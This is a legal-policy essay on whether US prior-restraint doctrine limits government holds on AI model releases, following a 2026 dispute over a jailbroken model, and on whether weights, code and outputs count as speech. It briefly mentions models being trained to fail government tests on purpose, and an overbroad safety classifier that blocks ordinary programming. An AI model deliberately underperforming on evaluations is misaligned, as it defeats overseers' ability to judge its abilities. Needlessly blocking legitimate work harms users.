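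On the public evidence, officials probably overestimated the danger of the jailbreak, which supports the argument that censors predict badly. The case gives less support to the other half of the argument, that a later court can see the harm. Once Anthropic had switched the model off, nobody could observe what attackers would have done with it, so a court reviewing the decision a year later would still have to guess.

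### Officials who err towards stopping

Emerson thought the worst problem with licensing was the people it employs and their incentives. A censor's career depends on finding things to suppress. The groups that want suppression complain loudly, while those who would have enjoyed the work are scattered and may never hear of it. An official can also stop a publication with a signature, but needs time, money and staff to prosecute one. The encyclopaedia article *Prior Restraint and Censorship* adds that when officials review everything before publication, they tend to suppress what they have doubts about.

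Some film censors were absurdly overzealous. Mayton describes one in Memphis who banned films showing train robberies, apparently because he had been robbed on a train in his youth. Another, a police sergeant, said he allowed "nothing pink or red". Prosecutors can also be overzealous, as Emerson accepted, but they normally have other crimes to deal with and less power over the result than censors do.

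An official reviewing AI models has some of the same incentives. If she approves the imagined model and criminals use it to shut down a hospital, people will blame her. If she delays a harmless model for a month, the developer will complain, but a hospital that would have used it to find a flaw sooner may never know.

In 2026, however, the officials involved also had strong reasons to allow models to be released. The administration's AI plan warned against smothering the technology in bureaucracy. The R Street Institute says industry leaders got the proposed review shortened by arguing that a longer one would slow American companies in their race with China. No single office runs the reviews, so nobody's career depends on blocking models the way a film censor's depended on banning films.

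The Fable dispute supports Emerson's view that officials say no easily. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points out that the government acted without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger. It also reports that an official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. That could be a sensible reason for a short delay, but it gave Anthropic no standard to meet, since only the government could say when its systems were ready.

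The episode fits less well with Emerson's prediction that censors go to extremes, because officials allowed both Fable and GPT-5.6 to be released within three weeks. Their caution still had some effect on Fable, which returned with a classifier that interrupts ordinary programming more often.

In Bickel's terms, an unpredictable restraint that freezes one model can also chill the release of others. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a blog post opposing the controls, predicts that companies will slow down new releases if the government can withdraw a model without explanation.

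### Trials and the collateral bar rule

Criminal defendants have protections that licence applicants lack. The government must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, under strict rules of evidence and often to a jury. A licensing official can refuse a licence on weaker grounds, and Emerson noted that courts reviewing the refusal tend to defer to the official's expertise.

Mayton doubted that juries do much to protect unpopular speakers, because jurors have seldom liked dissidents. He also noted that people who keep quiet out of fear never get a trial. For AI, the contrast is smaller still if the alternative to delay is damages or civil fines, since a plaintiff in an ordinary civil case only has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. But someone still has to bring the case and prove it, whereas after 12 June Anthropic had to satisfy the government while its models were off.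 The letter it had received did not include the specific danger.

Someone who thinks a law violates the First Amendment can usually break it and raise that objection as a defence. But under the collateral bar rule, a person who disobeys a court's injunction generally cannot defend himself by arguing that it was unconstitutional. He should have asked a court to lift it first. Stephen Barnett, in *The Puzzle of Prior Restraint* (1977), treated this rule as a major reason injunctions are more dangerous to speech than criminal laws.

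The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967). In April 1963, black ministers in Birmingham, Alabama, planned marches against segregation for Good Friday and Easter Sunday. A city ordinance required a permit, which the city commission could refuse on grounds as loose as "good order, morals or convenience". When a woman from their organisation asked for one, the commissioner of public safety, Eugene "Bull" Connor, replied that he would "picket you over to the City Jail". Two days before Good Friday, at the city's request, a state judge forbade marches without a permit after hearing only the city's side.

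The ministers marched anyway. The judge refused to consider whether his order or the ordinance was constitutional, and sentenced eight of them, including Martin Luther King Jr., to five days in jail and a $50 fine each. The Supreme Court upheld the sentences by five votes to four. Potter Stewart, who later wrote the "surely" test in the Pentagon Papers case, accepted that both the ordinance and the injunction raised serious constitutional questions, but held that the ministers should have gone to court before they marched. He indicated that the result might have been different if the injunction had been "transparently invalid", or if the ministers had challenged it promptly and the courts had delayed.

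Two years later the Court struck down the ordinance in a case arising from the same events, as *Walker v. Birmingham 388 U.S. 307 (1967)* records. It overturned Fred Shuttlesworth's conviction for marching without a permit, because a speaker may ignore an unconstitutional licensing law. But Shuttlesworth, one of the eight, remained subject to punishment for disobeying the injunction, even though it had copied that law.

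The rule doesn't apply directly to the letter of 12 June, because the letter came from a government department, not a court. If releasing a model is speech, a developer could in principle ignore an unconstitutional licence requirement and defend itself if the government prosecuted. Mayton thinks this freedom disappears if the licensing scheme is valid on its face and offers immediate court review. The freedom would probably be of little use to a large company anyway, because the company would be risking its business on a court decision years later.

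If the government instead asked a judge to stop a release, the rule would apply in full. The developer would at least get a hearing, and it could usually wait for one more easily than the ministers could, because a week's delay wouldn't make a model launch miss a fixed date like Easter.

### Favouring or punishing particular firms

The Birmingham case also shows how officials can use a permit system against people they dislike. The ministers offered to prove that the city clerk routinely issued permits to all other groups, and that the city had demanded the full commission's approval only from the ministers. Chief Justice Earl Warren argued in dissent that this made the ordinance even worse, because officials had used its vague wording to choose between speakers.

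The government's treatment of Fable has raised similar suspicions. The R Street Institute argues that the jailbreak technique also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government left alone. It also notes that President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label never before given to an American company. Transformer could not tell whether officials had acted out of concern for safety or to hurt a company they disliked.

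The difference in treatment may have innocent explanations. Fable might have been more dangerous than GPT-5.5 on harder targets. The official quoted by Transformer, via Axios, also said that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause its release, whereas OpenAI agreed to a delay when asked. Outsiders have no published standard against which to check these explanations.

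The small number of frontier models makes careful review easier, but it also makes bias harder to detect. The ministers in Birmingham could point to the many other groups that the city had granted permits. An AI company has only a few rivals, whose models differ in ability and safeguards, so officials can nearly always find some reason for treating two of them differently. A company that will soon need approval for its next model also has a reason not to sue over the last one. In June, one of Anthropic's customers went to court, but Anthropic did not.

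Governments can punish selectively as well. In an 1803 letter that Mayton quotes, President Thomas Jefferson recommended "a few prosecutions of the most prominent offenders" among newspapers that criticised his administration. During the First World War, the government brought about 2,000 prosecutions over speech, and imprisoned the socialist leader Eugene Debs for a speech against the war. Juries did little to prevent this. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) warns more generally that the government's power to sanction AI developers has few clear limits.

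Favouritism is easier when companies need a licence. A prosecutor who wants to harm a disfavoured company must find a law it has broken and persuade a court, whereas a licensing official can simply withhold permission while the company loses sales. Of the arguments for distrusting restraint in advance, this one seems to apply most strongly to AI, because it depends only on officials having wide discretion over a few firms.

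### What the public never sees

Readers never see a book that a censor bans, so they cannot judge whether the censor was right. Emerson added that the censor's decisions also tend to escape attention, because officials often settle matters informally and their reasons may never become public. A prosecution, by contrast, usually attracts publicity. He admitted that publicity has drawbacks, since an obscenity trial can advertise the book.

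Mayton would answer that the public never sees a book that its author abandons for fear of prison, either, and that there isn't even a record of a refusal. But when the government seeks an injunction, it normally has to argue against an opponent in court, and people can follow the dispute.

Outsiders could argue about Fable in some detail because it had already been on sale, and because Anthropic described the jailbreak and later tested other models. They had much less information about GPT-5.6 during its limited preview, and would have even less about a model that officials stopped before anyone else had used it. Publishing the test results would give them more evidence, although a detailed account of how a model breaks into software might help attackers.

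The decisions themselves are also hard to examine. The government did not publish its letter to Anthropic, and it has withheld the review framework and related records. Some secrecy about cyber weapons is reasonable, but it prevents the public from learning how often the reviewers are wrong.

### When punishment silences more

Emerson accepted that severe and ruthlessly enforced punishment could suppress more speech than a licensing system. He thought this would be unusual in an open society, but Mayton thought it was normal.

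Mayton starts from the economics of deterrence, in which a threatened penalty deters roughly in proportion to its size multiplied by the chance of incurring it. The cost of going to court adds to the deterrent. Most publishers are businesses that want little legal risk, and they can easily switch to something safer. A bookseller under pressure stocks *Cosmopolitan* instead of *Playgirl*, and no court considers whether *Playgirl* was lawful because nobody brings a case.

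Suppose the developer of the imagined flaw-finding model expects to earn $20 million a month from it and sees a 1% chance that a break-in will lead to a $5 billion judgment. A 30-day delay would cost it about $20 million in sales, while the expected cost of liability is $50 million before legal fees. A cautious company would also give extra weight to the possibility of ruin. It might abandon the model or make it refuse all questions about software flaws. The hospital would then never get the model's help, whereas a delay would have postponed that help by a month.

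AI companies can easily censor themselves in this way by tuning their classifiers to block more. Anthropic said that many users already found Fable's safeguards too broad. The company had its own reasons for caution, so this is not evidence of the effects of liability. But it shows how a developer can release a model on time and still keep people with legitimate questions from using much of it.

The calculation favours delay only if the delay ends after 30 days and replaces liability. A government can impose both delay and liability. Justice White thought the government could still prosecute newspapers after failing to stop them from publishing, and an AI developer might wait for approval and then face the same $5 billion claim. Some companies might still accept a review for the sake of certainty. Emerson noticed that some publishers preferred licensing for this reason, but he worried about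 bolder people who would rather take the risk and publish.

Mayton's argument also gives less support to official reviews of AI models than it appears to. He wanted courts to prefer injunctions to punishment because a judge hears both sides about a particular publication before stopping it. Justice Felix Frankfurter had made a similar point in a 1957 obscenity case, writing that a bookseller is safer if he risks punishment only after ignoring a specific court order. But Mayton thought licensing by officials was about as harmful as punishment unless a court could review their decisions promptly. In June 2026 the government sent a letter instead of asking a judge for an order, so it did not use the method he defended.

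Mayton accepted criminal penalties for breaking limits on campaign donations, because anyone can count the money, but distrusted them for vaguely defined offences. By the same reasoning, a fine for skipping a listed safety test should deter fewer developers from harmless releases than a fine for creating "unreasonable risk".

Other sceptics concluded that "prior restraint" is too broad a category to be useful. John Jeffries, in *Rethinking Prior Restraint* (1983), objected to grouping injunctions with licensing systems, which work very differently. Scordato (1989) argued that the usual reasons for treating prior restraints as worse than later punishment are logically incoherent. According to Helle (1995), the media lawyer Floyd Abrams said he was very tempted to call everything he plausibly could a prior restraint, because of the taboo attached to the term.

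In *The Proper Role of the Prior Restraint Doctrine in First Amendment Theory* (1984), Martin Redish kept a narrower version of the doctrine. He objected to prior restraints mainly because they stop speech before an independent court has fully and fairly decided whether the Constitution protects it. On this view, a permanent injunction after a trial can be easier to justify than a temporary order before one. If releasing a model counts as speech, even a 30-day hold by officials would therefore need a strong defence.

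## Whether releasing an AI model is speech

The presumption against prior restraints protects speech, so a developer can rely on it only if releasing an AI model is speech. Mark and Scher point out that the Supreme Court has never decided whether ordinary software or the text that AI models produce is speech. Lower courts have ruled on computer code several times since the 1990s, usually because a government or company wanted to stop someone from putting a program online.

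A release can involve four things, and a court could treat each differently. The developer might publish research papers and source code, the program text that engineers write. It might publish the weights, or it might let people use the model on its own servers. When people use the model, it also produces outputs, such as answers, images or working programs. The developer of the imagined flaw-finding model could sell access while keeping its weights and source code secret.

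Lawyers also distinguish between coverage and protection. The First Amendment covers a newspaper article that damages someone's reputation, so a court must apply free-speech rules to it, but the newspaper may still lose the case. Most of the argument about AI models is over coverage.

### Encryption code

In the early 1990s, the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. According to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026), he first had to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence. The State Department refused permission for the source code and the academic paper describing the algorithm (Rozenshtein, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, 2024).

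Bernstein sued and won. The trial judge held that source code is a language, much like mathematical or musical notation. She said the same of object code, the 1s and 0s a computer makes from source code in order to run it. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, but on narrower grounds. It found that cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely and let colleagues check them. It gave no opinion on object code. A dissenting judge called encryption source code "a building tool", whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

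The panel's opinion has no legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The rehearing never took place. Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein, while SAN says that regulators loosened the rules and the case ended on a technicality a few years later. Either way, *Bernstein* left no binding rule in the Ninth Circuit, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, although people still cite the case for the slogan "code is speech".

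*Junger v. Daley* (2000) binds lower federal courts only in Ohio and three other states. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The judges compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read even though most people cannot. They did not ask whether anyone had used Junger's code to communicate.

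The judges thought that a program's function should count when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. They sent the case back for intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether the export rules would pass. To pass, a rule must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, without restricting much more speech than that interest requires.

The law professor Orin Kerr objected that *Junger* would turn almost anything into speech. The best way to explain a new padlock is to let someone take it apart, but that does not make the padlock speech. He wrote that robbing a bank is likewise the most instructive way to teach bank robbery.

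### DVD code and printable guns

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley for posting a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. Federal copyright law forbids distributing such tools. The Second Circuit accepted that the First Amendment covered his posting, because programmers can learn from each other's code, whether source or object. But it held that commands sent to a computer are never speech, and that code sent to an ordinary user may or may not be. Corley lost because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs rather than the information its code conveyed to readers.

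In *Corley*, the court accepted that the code was partly speech but still upheld an injunction forbidding Corley to post it in future. The court applied only intermediate scrutiny and did not require proof that harm would "surely" follow, the standard Justice Stewart used in the Pentagon Papers case. A developer facing a government delay could therefore persuade a court that releasing a model is speech and still not get the benefit of the presumption against prior restraints.

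The most recent appeals ruling on code concerns Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer. With one set of files, anyone with a printer can make a plastic single-shot pistol with no serial number. The company had already fought the federal government and settled, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts. In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general threatened legal action unless it stopped publishing the files for the state's residents. The company took the files offline and mailed them to customers on USB drives instead. That November, New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who was not a licensed gun manufacturer.

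Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, spent years disputing whether a court in Texas or New Jersey should hear the case. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, ruled against them. Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) wrote in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with "no expressive purpose, use, or intent".

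Krause rejected the comparison between code and a musical score, because people always express something when they play or compose music, whereas code can do a job without communicating anything. She thought code was closer to an aeronautical chart, which courts have treated as a product even though it conveys information. In her view, judges should consider what kind of code it is, who sends it to whom, how and why people use it, and what, if anything, it communicates.

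The company lost because its complaint did not say enough about any of this. It listed its files mostly by type and subject, and it turned down the trial court's offer to let it add details. The Third Circuit left open the possibility that gun files can be speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that the ruling improved technology companies' chances, since the judges agreed that some code qualifies as speech. But the ruling requires the publisher to show that its code expresses something.

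The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April, as Knapp (2026) reports in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". The Court then told New Jersey to respond by 26 October. Edwards (2026) cautions in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that a single justice can ask for a response, so the order doesn't mean that the Court will take the case. If the Court took the case and Defense Distributed won, AI developers would have a much better claim that the First Amendment covers their source code, but they would still have to argue that weights are "communicative".

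Other publishers of gun files already describe them as art. AmmoLand's *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit, Accuses California Of Policing 3D Gun Speech* (2026) covers a suit by a Florida designer who calls his files digital sculptures. He says one of his designs mocks the governor of Pennsylvania and the instructions are full of jokes. An AI developer could try a similar argument by announcing that it was publishing its weights to protest regulation. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would apply to such a release, but thinks the government could still restrict it if it had an important reason unrelated to the protest.

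### Research and source code

Research papers are the easiest to classify as speech. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect AI research at universities, and probably at companies too, though perhaps less strongly. They also think it likely protects the algorithms developers use to train and run models. Engineers write these algorithms in programming languages such as Python and discuss them with one another, as cryptographers did with Snuffle.

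Someone who publishes code may still lose in court, as Corley did. In 2008 a federal court in Arizona allowed the prosecution of an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, despite his argument that code is speech. Even so, a government that wanted to hold back an AI model would do better not to restrict papers and source code. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June restricted access to two models but not to the research behind them.

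### Weights

Rozenshtein compares the source code for a tiny AI model with the model's weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer could not say what the weights mean. He concludes that weights resemble object code because they instruct a machine but are no use for communicating with another person.

He developed the argument with two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, in the Lawfare article *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They were defending SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that a model lacked certain extremely dangerous abilities or to take precautions against misuse. Conduct normally counts as expression only if someone means it to convey a particular message and the audience is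 likely to understand it. The three professors argued that a model's weights don't meet this test, because a training process produces them rather than a person, and hardly anyone can read them.

They also argued that the bill regulated weights because of what the weights do. They compared it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry summer, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) reaches the same conclusion, classifying the sharing of weights as conduct.

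Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, takes the opposite view of language models in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). His argument starts with developers' choices about which speech to train a model on and how much weight to give it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that compiling and curating other people's speech can itself be expression, even when a company uses algorithms to do it. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC's. China's government audits training data for this reason, and the country's ruling party has released a chatbot trained to represent Xi Jinping's political philosophy.

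Paradis also doubts that it matters whether anyone can read the weights, since nobody can read the marks on a CD-ROM either. He treats weights as data that represent human speech, and so as speech themselves. He sees algorithms as mostly instructions, which courts protect less. Mark and Scher agree with him that "code" is too broad a category, but they rank the two the other way round, with algorithms likely protected and weights not.

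Paradis is probably right that numbers people cannot read can carry speech. But unlike a music file, which plays back the song a band recorded, a model's weights produce answers that nobody chose in advance. His argument is strongest against a law that dictates which texts a developer may train on or which opinions a model may favour. It is weaker against a 30-day hold on release to check whether a model can break into a hospital's network, because officials would be testing an ability, and the developer's choice of sources would matter little.

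Courts have also not settled how far *NetChoice* reaches. In August 2026 a federal judge in California again refused to block a state law that requires parents' consent before social media companies show children algorithmic feeds. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, the judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what a user will find interesting are not protected speech. If an algorithm that selects posts is not protected, a developer may struggle to persuade a court that model weights are protected because someone selected the training data.

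### Access to a hosted model

In 2026 the government restricted people's use of hosted models, not the publication of weights. Even Rozenshtein, who denies a general right to publish weights, thinks users may have a right to run a model. He compares models to video games, whose sale the government could not ban even if their object code is not speech.

In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had represented Bernstein, objected to the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It argued that freedom of expression requires access to important software tools, and that the controls raised the same concerns as the old limits on encryption. It accepted that real cybersecurity risks might eventually justify limited rules. EFF relies on the principle that "code is speech", which is broader than anything the 1990s cases established. But its argument about access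 doesn't need that principle, because someone who uses Fable to write a campaign leaflet has lost a tool for speaking even if the model's weights are not speech.

How much users have lost depends on what else they can use. A rule that passes intermediate scrutiny normally leaves people other ways to communicate, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. A delay before launch leaves users no worse off than before, whereas the June letter led Anthropic to withdraw a model that people had already built into their work.

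CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the letter, is a California company that makes drafting software for lawyers, and that its developers in Canada lost access at once. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Those developers probably could not bring their own First Amendment claim, because foreigners outside the United States generally have no First Amendment rights. Foreigners living in the country do have them, and the letter covered them too. American users also lost access, although the letter did not require that.

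### Outputs

It is hard to say whose speech a language model's speech-like outputs are. The essay on SB 1047 notes that ChatGPT can accurately describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers presumably know nothing. Salib argues in a longer article that nobody with First Amendment rights is speaking here. The user asked because she didn't know the answer, and the developer built the system to produce almost any text. Parents similarly influence how their children talk, but we don't treat a child's remark as the parents' speech. The AI has no constitutional rights. A company's right to speak derives from the people in it, so the company cannot claim an answer as its speech if none of them expressed it.

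Salib would still give outputs some protection, because people use them to write and have an interest in reading them. Under this approach, a rule that burdens AI as a writing tool would face intermediate scrutiny, while one that burdens only people's interest in reading outputs would need just a legitimate and genuine reason.

Other scholars want stronger protection. Cass Sunstein has suggested that outputs are best understood as the user's speech, while Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson have suggested that in many common cases they are the speech of the model's creators. Mark and Scher think the user has the better claim to be the speaker, because someone who directs a model to produce a speech or a picture means to say something with it, even if the result isn't quite what she had in mind. They doubt that having a reader is enough to make an output speech, since the sound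 of a falling tree doesn't become speech when someone hears it.

Volokh also relies on the rights of listeners, citing *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). The law in *Lamont* required the Post Office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck the law down based on the addressee's right to receive the mail, and did not need to decide whether the foreign sender had any rights. The Court did so even though returning a card is a small burden, which fits awkwardly with Salib's lenient test for reading. Because the law delayed mail rather than banning it, *Lamont* is also a useful precedent for a user who objects to waiting for a model. The government would reply that the law singled out political opinions, whereas a review of a model's hacking abilities does not.

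The main court ruling on AI outputs came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies for damages after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024, following months of conversations with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. According to the Associated Press's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026), the chatbot told him it loved him and urged him to "come home to me as soon as possible". The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words.

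In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the case. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, which left room for Volokh's argument. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, argued in a brief that AI output deserves the same protection as expression made with any other tool, as Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit* reports. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court ruled on the question. Conway's decision is preliminary and binds no other judge, and it concerned damages rather than a delay.

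### What the government would have to show

The answer to the speech question largely determines how hard it is to defend a 30-day hold on the flaw-finding model.

| How a court sees the hold | Test | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| It restricts protected speech because of its content | Presumption against prior restraints, and strict scrutiny of the underlying rule | For a ban, near-certain and immediate grave harm. For a licence, at least fair procedures and a rule narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
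| It targets what the model can do and burdens speech only as a side effect | Intermediate scrutiny | An important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and a hold not much broader than necessary |
| It does not restrict speech at all | No First Amendment test | A rational reason, and legal authority for the hold |

A court would have to look at what officials are testing for. If they hold a model back because it writes clear instructions for making a biological weapon, they object to the content of the text. Mark and Scher think a court could well call this a restriction on content and apply strict scrutiny. Officials who hold back the flaw-finding model because it can break into a network by itself are objecting to something closer to an act. The same model could both write and act, for example by writing a report on the hospital's flaws and then exploiting them.

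Strict scrutiny would not necessarily defeat the government. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred an American group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to organisations the government had designated as terrorist. The Court did not require proof that either organisation was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher take this as a sign that courts would accept a risk of future harm from AI as a compelling reason. But the law in *Holder* punished people with prison and did not require a licence, so the case doesn't show what the government would need in order to hold speech back in advance.

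Courts seem most likely to apply intermediate scrutiny to a hold based on a model's cyber abilities. They have repeatedly upheld limits on software because the limits targeted its function. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), the appeals court in Washington, D.C., where Legion brought its case, rejected a challenge to the copyright law at issue in *Corley* for this reason.

The government could still fail this test. The SB 1047 essay gives the example of a regulator that rejects every developer's safety certificate without reading it. A 30-day hold in which officials tested nothing would have the same weakness. The June letter was also very broad. If officials were mainly concerned about a jailbreak that helped users find software flaws, it is hard to see why they needed to stop a foreign lawyer in New York from using Fable to edit a contract.

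Even if releasing a model's weights or outputs is not speech, the First Amendment would still protect what the developer says about the government. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. But a company that relies on this protection has to prove why officials acted.

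### Using the reasons without the rule

Some of the reasons for the presumption, such as the danger of favouritism, apply whether or not a court calls the model speech.

But those reasons have not produced a presumption against licences in general. Drugs, aircraft designs and nuclear reactors all need government approval in the United States, and Mark and Scher use all three as models for AI. A drug regulator, too, may delay a useful medicine for fear of being blamed for approving a dangerous one. Courts treat speech differently partly because a government that controls speech can hide its own mistakes and silence its critics.

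A general-purpose model falls between a drug and a newspaper. People use the same model to investigate their government and to look for flaws in software, so officials who hold back the whole model to prevent hacking also stop the investigations. The reasons for the presumption against prior restraint therefore apply more strongly to holding back the whole model than to requiring the developer to filter out a narrow set of hacking requests, provided that the filter works.

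Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would still build First Amendment protections into any system for licensing them. Mark and Scher give a practical reason for a similar approach. If lawmakers assume that courts will strongly protect AI models, a court is less likely to strike down the system after companies and officials have come to depend on it.

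Lawmakers could adopt the Freedman safeguards without the doctrine's requirement of proof that disaster would "surely" follow. Few tests of an unreleased model could provide that proof.

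## What a lawful delay would need

Even if releasing an AI model is speech, the government could lawfully delay the release for a short time. American courts have let officials require advance approval for films and park rallies, as long as they follow procedures that limit their power.

### Films, bookshops and park permits

The strictest procedures, the Freedman safeguards, come from a dispute over a film shown at a Baltimore cinema. In 1962 the cinema's owner, Ronald Freedman, challenged Maryland's film censorship by showing *Revenge at Daybreak* without first submitting it to the state's censors. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland* describes it as an unobjectionable French film about the Irish revolution of 1916. Maryland admitted that it would have licensed the film, but convicted Freedman for not submitting it.

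The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1965. The justices accepted that a state could ask to see films in advance, but objected to Maryland's procedure. The censors had no deadline. If they refused a film, the cinema had to sue and persuade a judge that the film was lawful, and it couldn't show the film in the meantime. In the only reported case that gave the timing, the first ruling took four months and final victory on appeal took six. Maryland's highest court had overruled the censors in every reported case, so in those cases the delay had only kept lawful films off the screen.

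Justice William Brennan set out what a lawful scheme needs. The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it. Any hold before the court rules must be as short as possible, and the court must reach a final decision promptly. Brennan thought that without these rules, a censor's refusal could be final in practice, because few cinemas would pay for a long lawsuit over one film.

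Brennan pointed to New York's procedure for obscene books as a model. A judge there held a hearing one day after both sides had stated their positions, and ruled within two days of the hearing. But Brennan accepted a slower timetable for films if distributors could submit them well before opening night. AI developers could probably submit their models early too, since they already test them for weeks before launch.

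The U.S. Supreme Court considered a different kind of delay in *FW/PBS, Inc. v. Dallas* (1990). Dallas required licences for adult bookshops, cinemas and similar businesses. The police chief had 30 days to approve an application, but only if the health department, the fire department and a building official had all approved the premises, and those three had no deadline.

In Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's view, a licensing scheme is invalid if officials can refuse a licence for any reason they like or take as long as they like to decide. She pointed out that giving applicants a telephone number does not set a time limit. The Court held that Dallas could not enforce its licence requirement against businesses protected by the First Amendment.

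The justices disagreed about who should have to go to court. O'Connor, writing for only three of them on this point, thought the city needed a deadline and prompt court review but did not have to bring the case or prove it. She reasoned that the city was checking applicants' general qualifications, and that a business that cannot open without a licence has a strong reason to sue. Three other justices would have required all of the Freedman safeguards.

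Officials would be judging a particular model, as Maryland's censors judged a particular film. An AI developer has more at stake than a cinema with one film, but O'Connor's assumption that a large stake leads to a lawsuit did not hold in June 2026, when Anthropic did not sue. That is a good reason to make the government, rather than the developer, go to court.

The rules are looser for permits that don't depend on what people say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a U.S. Supreme Court case, campaigners for legal marijuana had received permits for some park rallies and not others. They argued that the park authority should have to start a court case each time it refused a permit. The justices unanimously disagreed, because anyone planning an event for more than 50 people needed a permit, whether the event was a protest or a picnic.

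Chicago's rules still needed clear standards and effective court review. They met these requirements because officials had at most 28 days to decide, could refuse only on 13 listed grounds, and had to explain a refusal in writing. One of the grounds was "an unreasonable danger" to people's health or safety, which suggests that a fairly general safety standard can be specific enough.

A government that delays models because they can break into networks would compare its review to Chicago's. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Chicago was allocating space in its own parks, whereas a developer runs a model on private servers. Chicago's officials also did not examine what anyone planned to present. If the officials reviewing a model judged what it writes, the developer could reasonably ask for all of the Freedman safeguards.

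### One model under a compliant scheme

Suppose Congress adopts the full set, and the developer of the imagined flaw-finding model submits it on 1 March. Under the published threshold, officials may object only if a model breaks into a typical hospital network without human help in more than one in ten attempts. The developer can run a similar test beforehand, so it has a fair idea of the result.

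The agency has until 31 March to object. If it doesn't, the developer may release the model on 1 April. If it does, it must give the developer written reasons and ask a federal judge to block the release, both by the same deadline. The developer must then wait up to ten more days for the judge to rule. The government must prove that the model exceeds the threshold and that releasing it would make break-ins more likely. If the judge is not persuaded, or has not ruled by 10 April, the developer may release the model.

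The hardest part to write would be what the government has to prove. Maryland's censors could try to show that a film was obscene and therefore unprotected, but there is no equivalent category for AI models. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) proposes that before restricting an American model whose weights are private, the government should have to show that open-weight and foreign models do not already have the same ability. Otherwise the restriction may just push users towards models that no American authority can patch, monitor or switch off.

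Early in the Fable dispute, this would have forced officials to run the kind of comparison that Anthropic published only at the end. But a model might find the same flaws as its rivals at a hundredth of the cost, which could matter a lot to criminals. So the law would need to compare how reliably and cheaply models perform a task, as well as whether they can do it.

A published threshold also conflicts with the secrecy of the government's tests. Developers who knew the exact questions could train a model to fail them, and the questions might help attackers. Congress could publish the ability officials test for and the score that triggers an objection, while keeping the test material secret. The judge could see that material in private, as judges did with classified evidence in the Pentagon Papers case.

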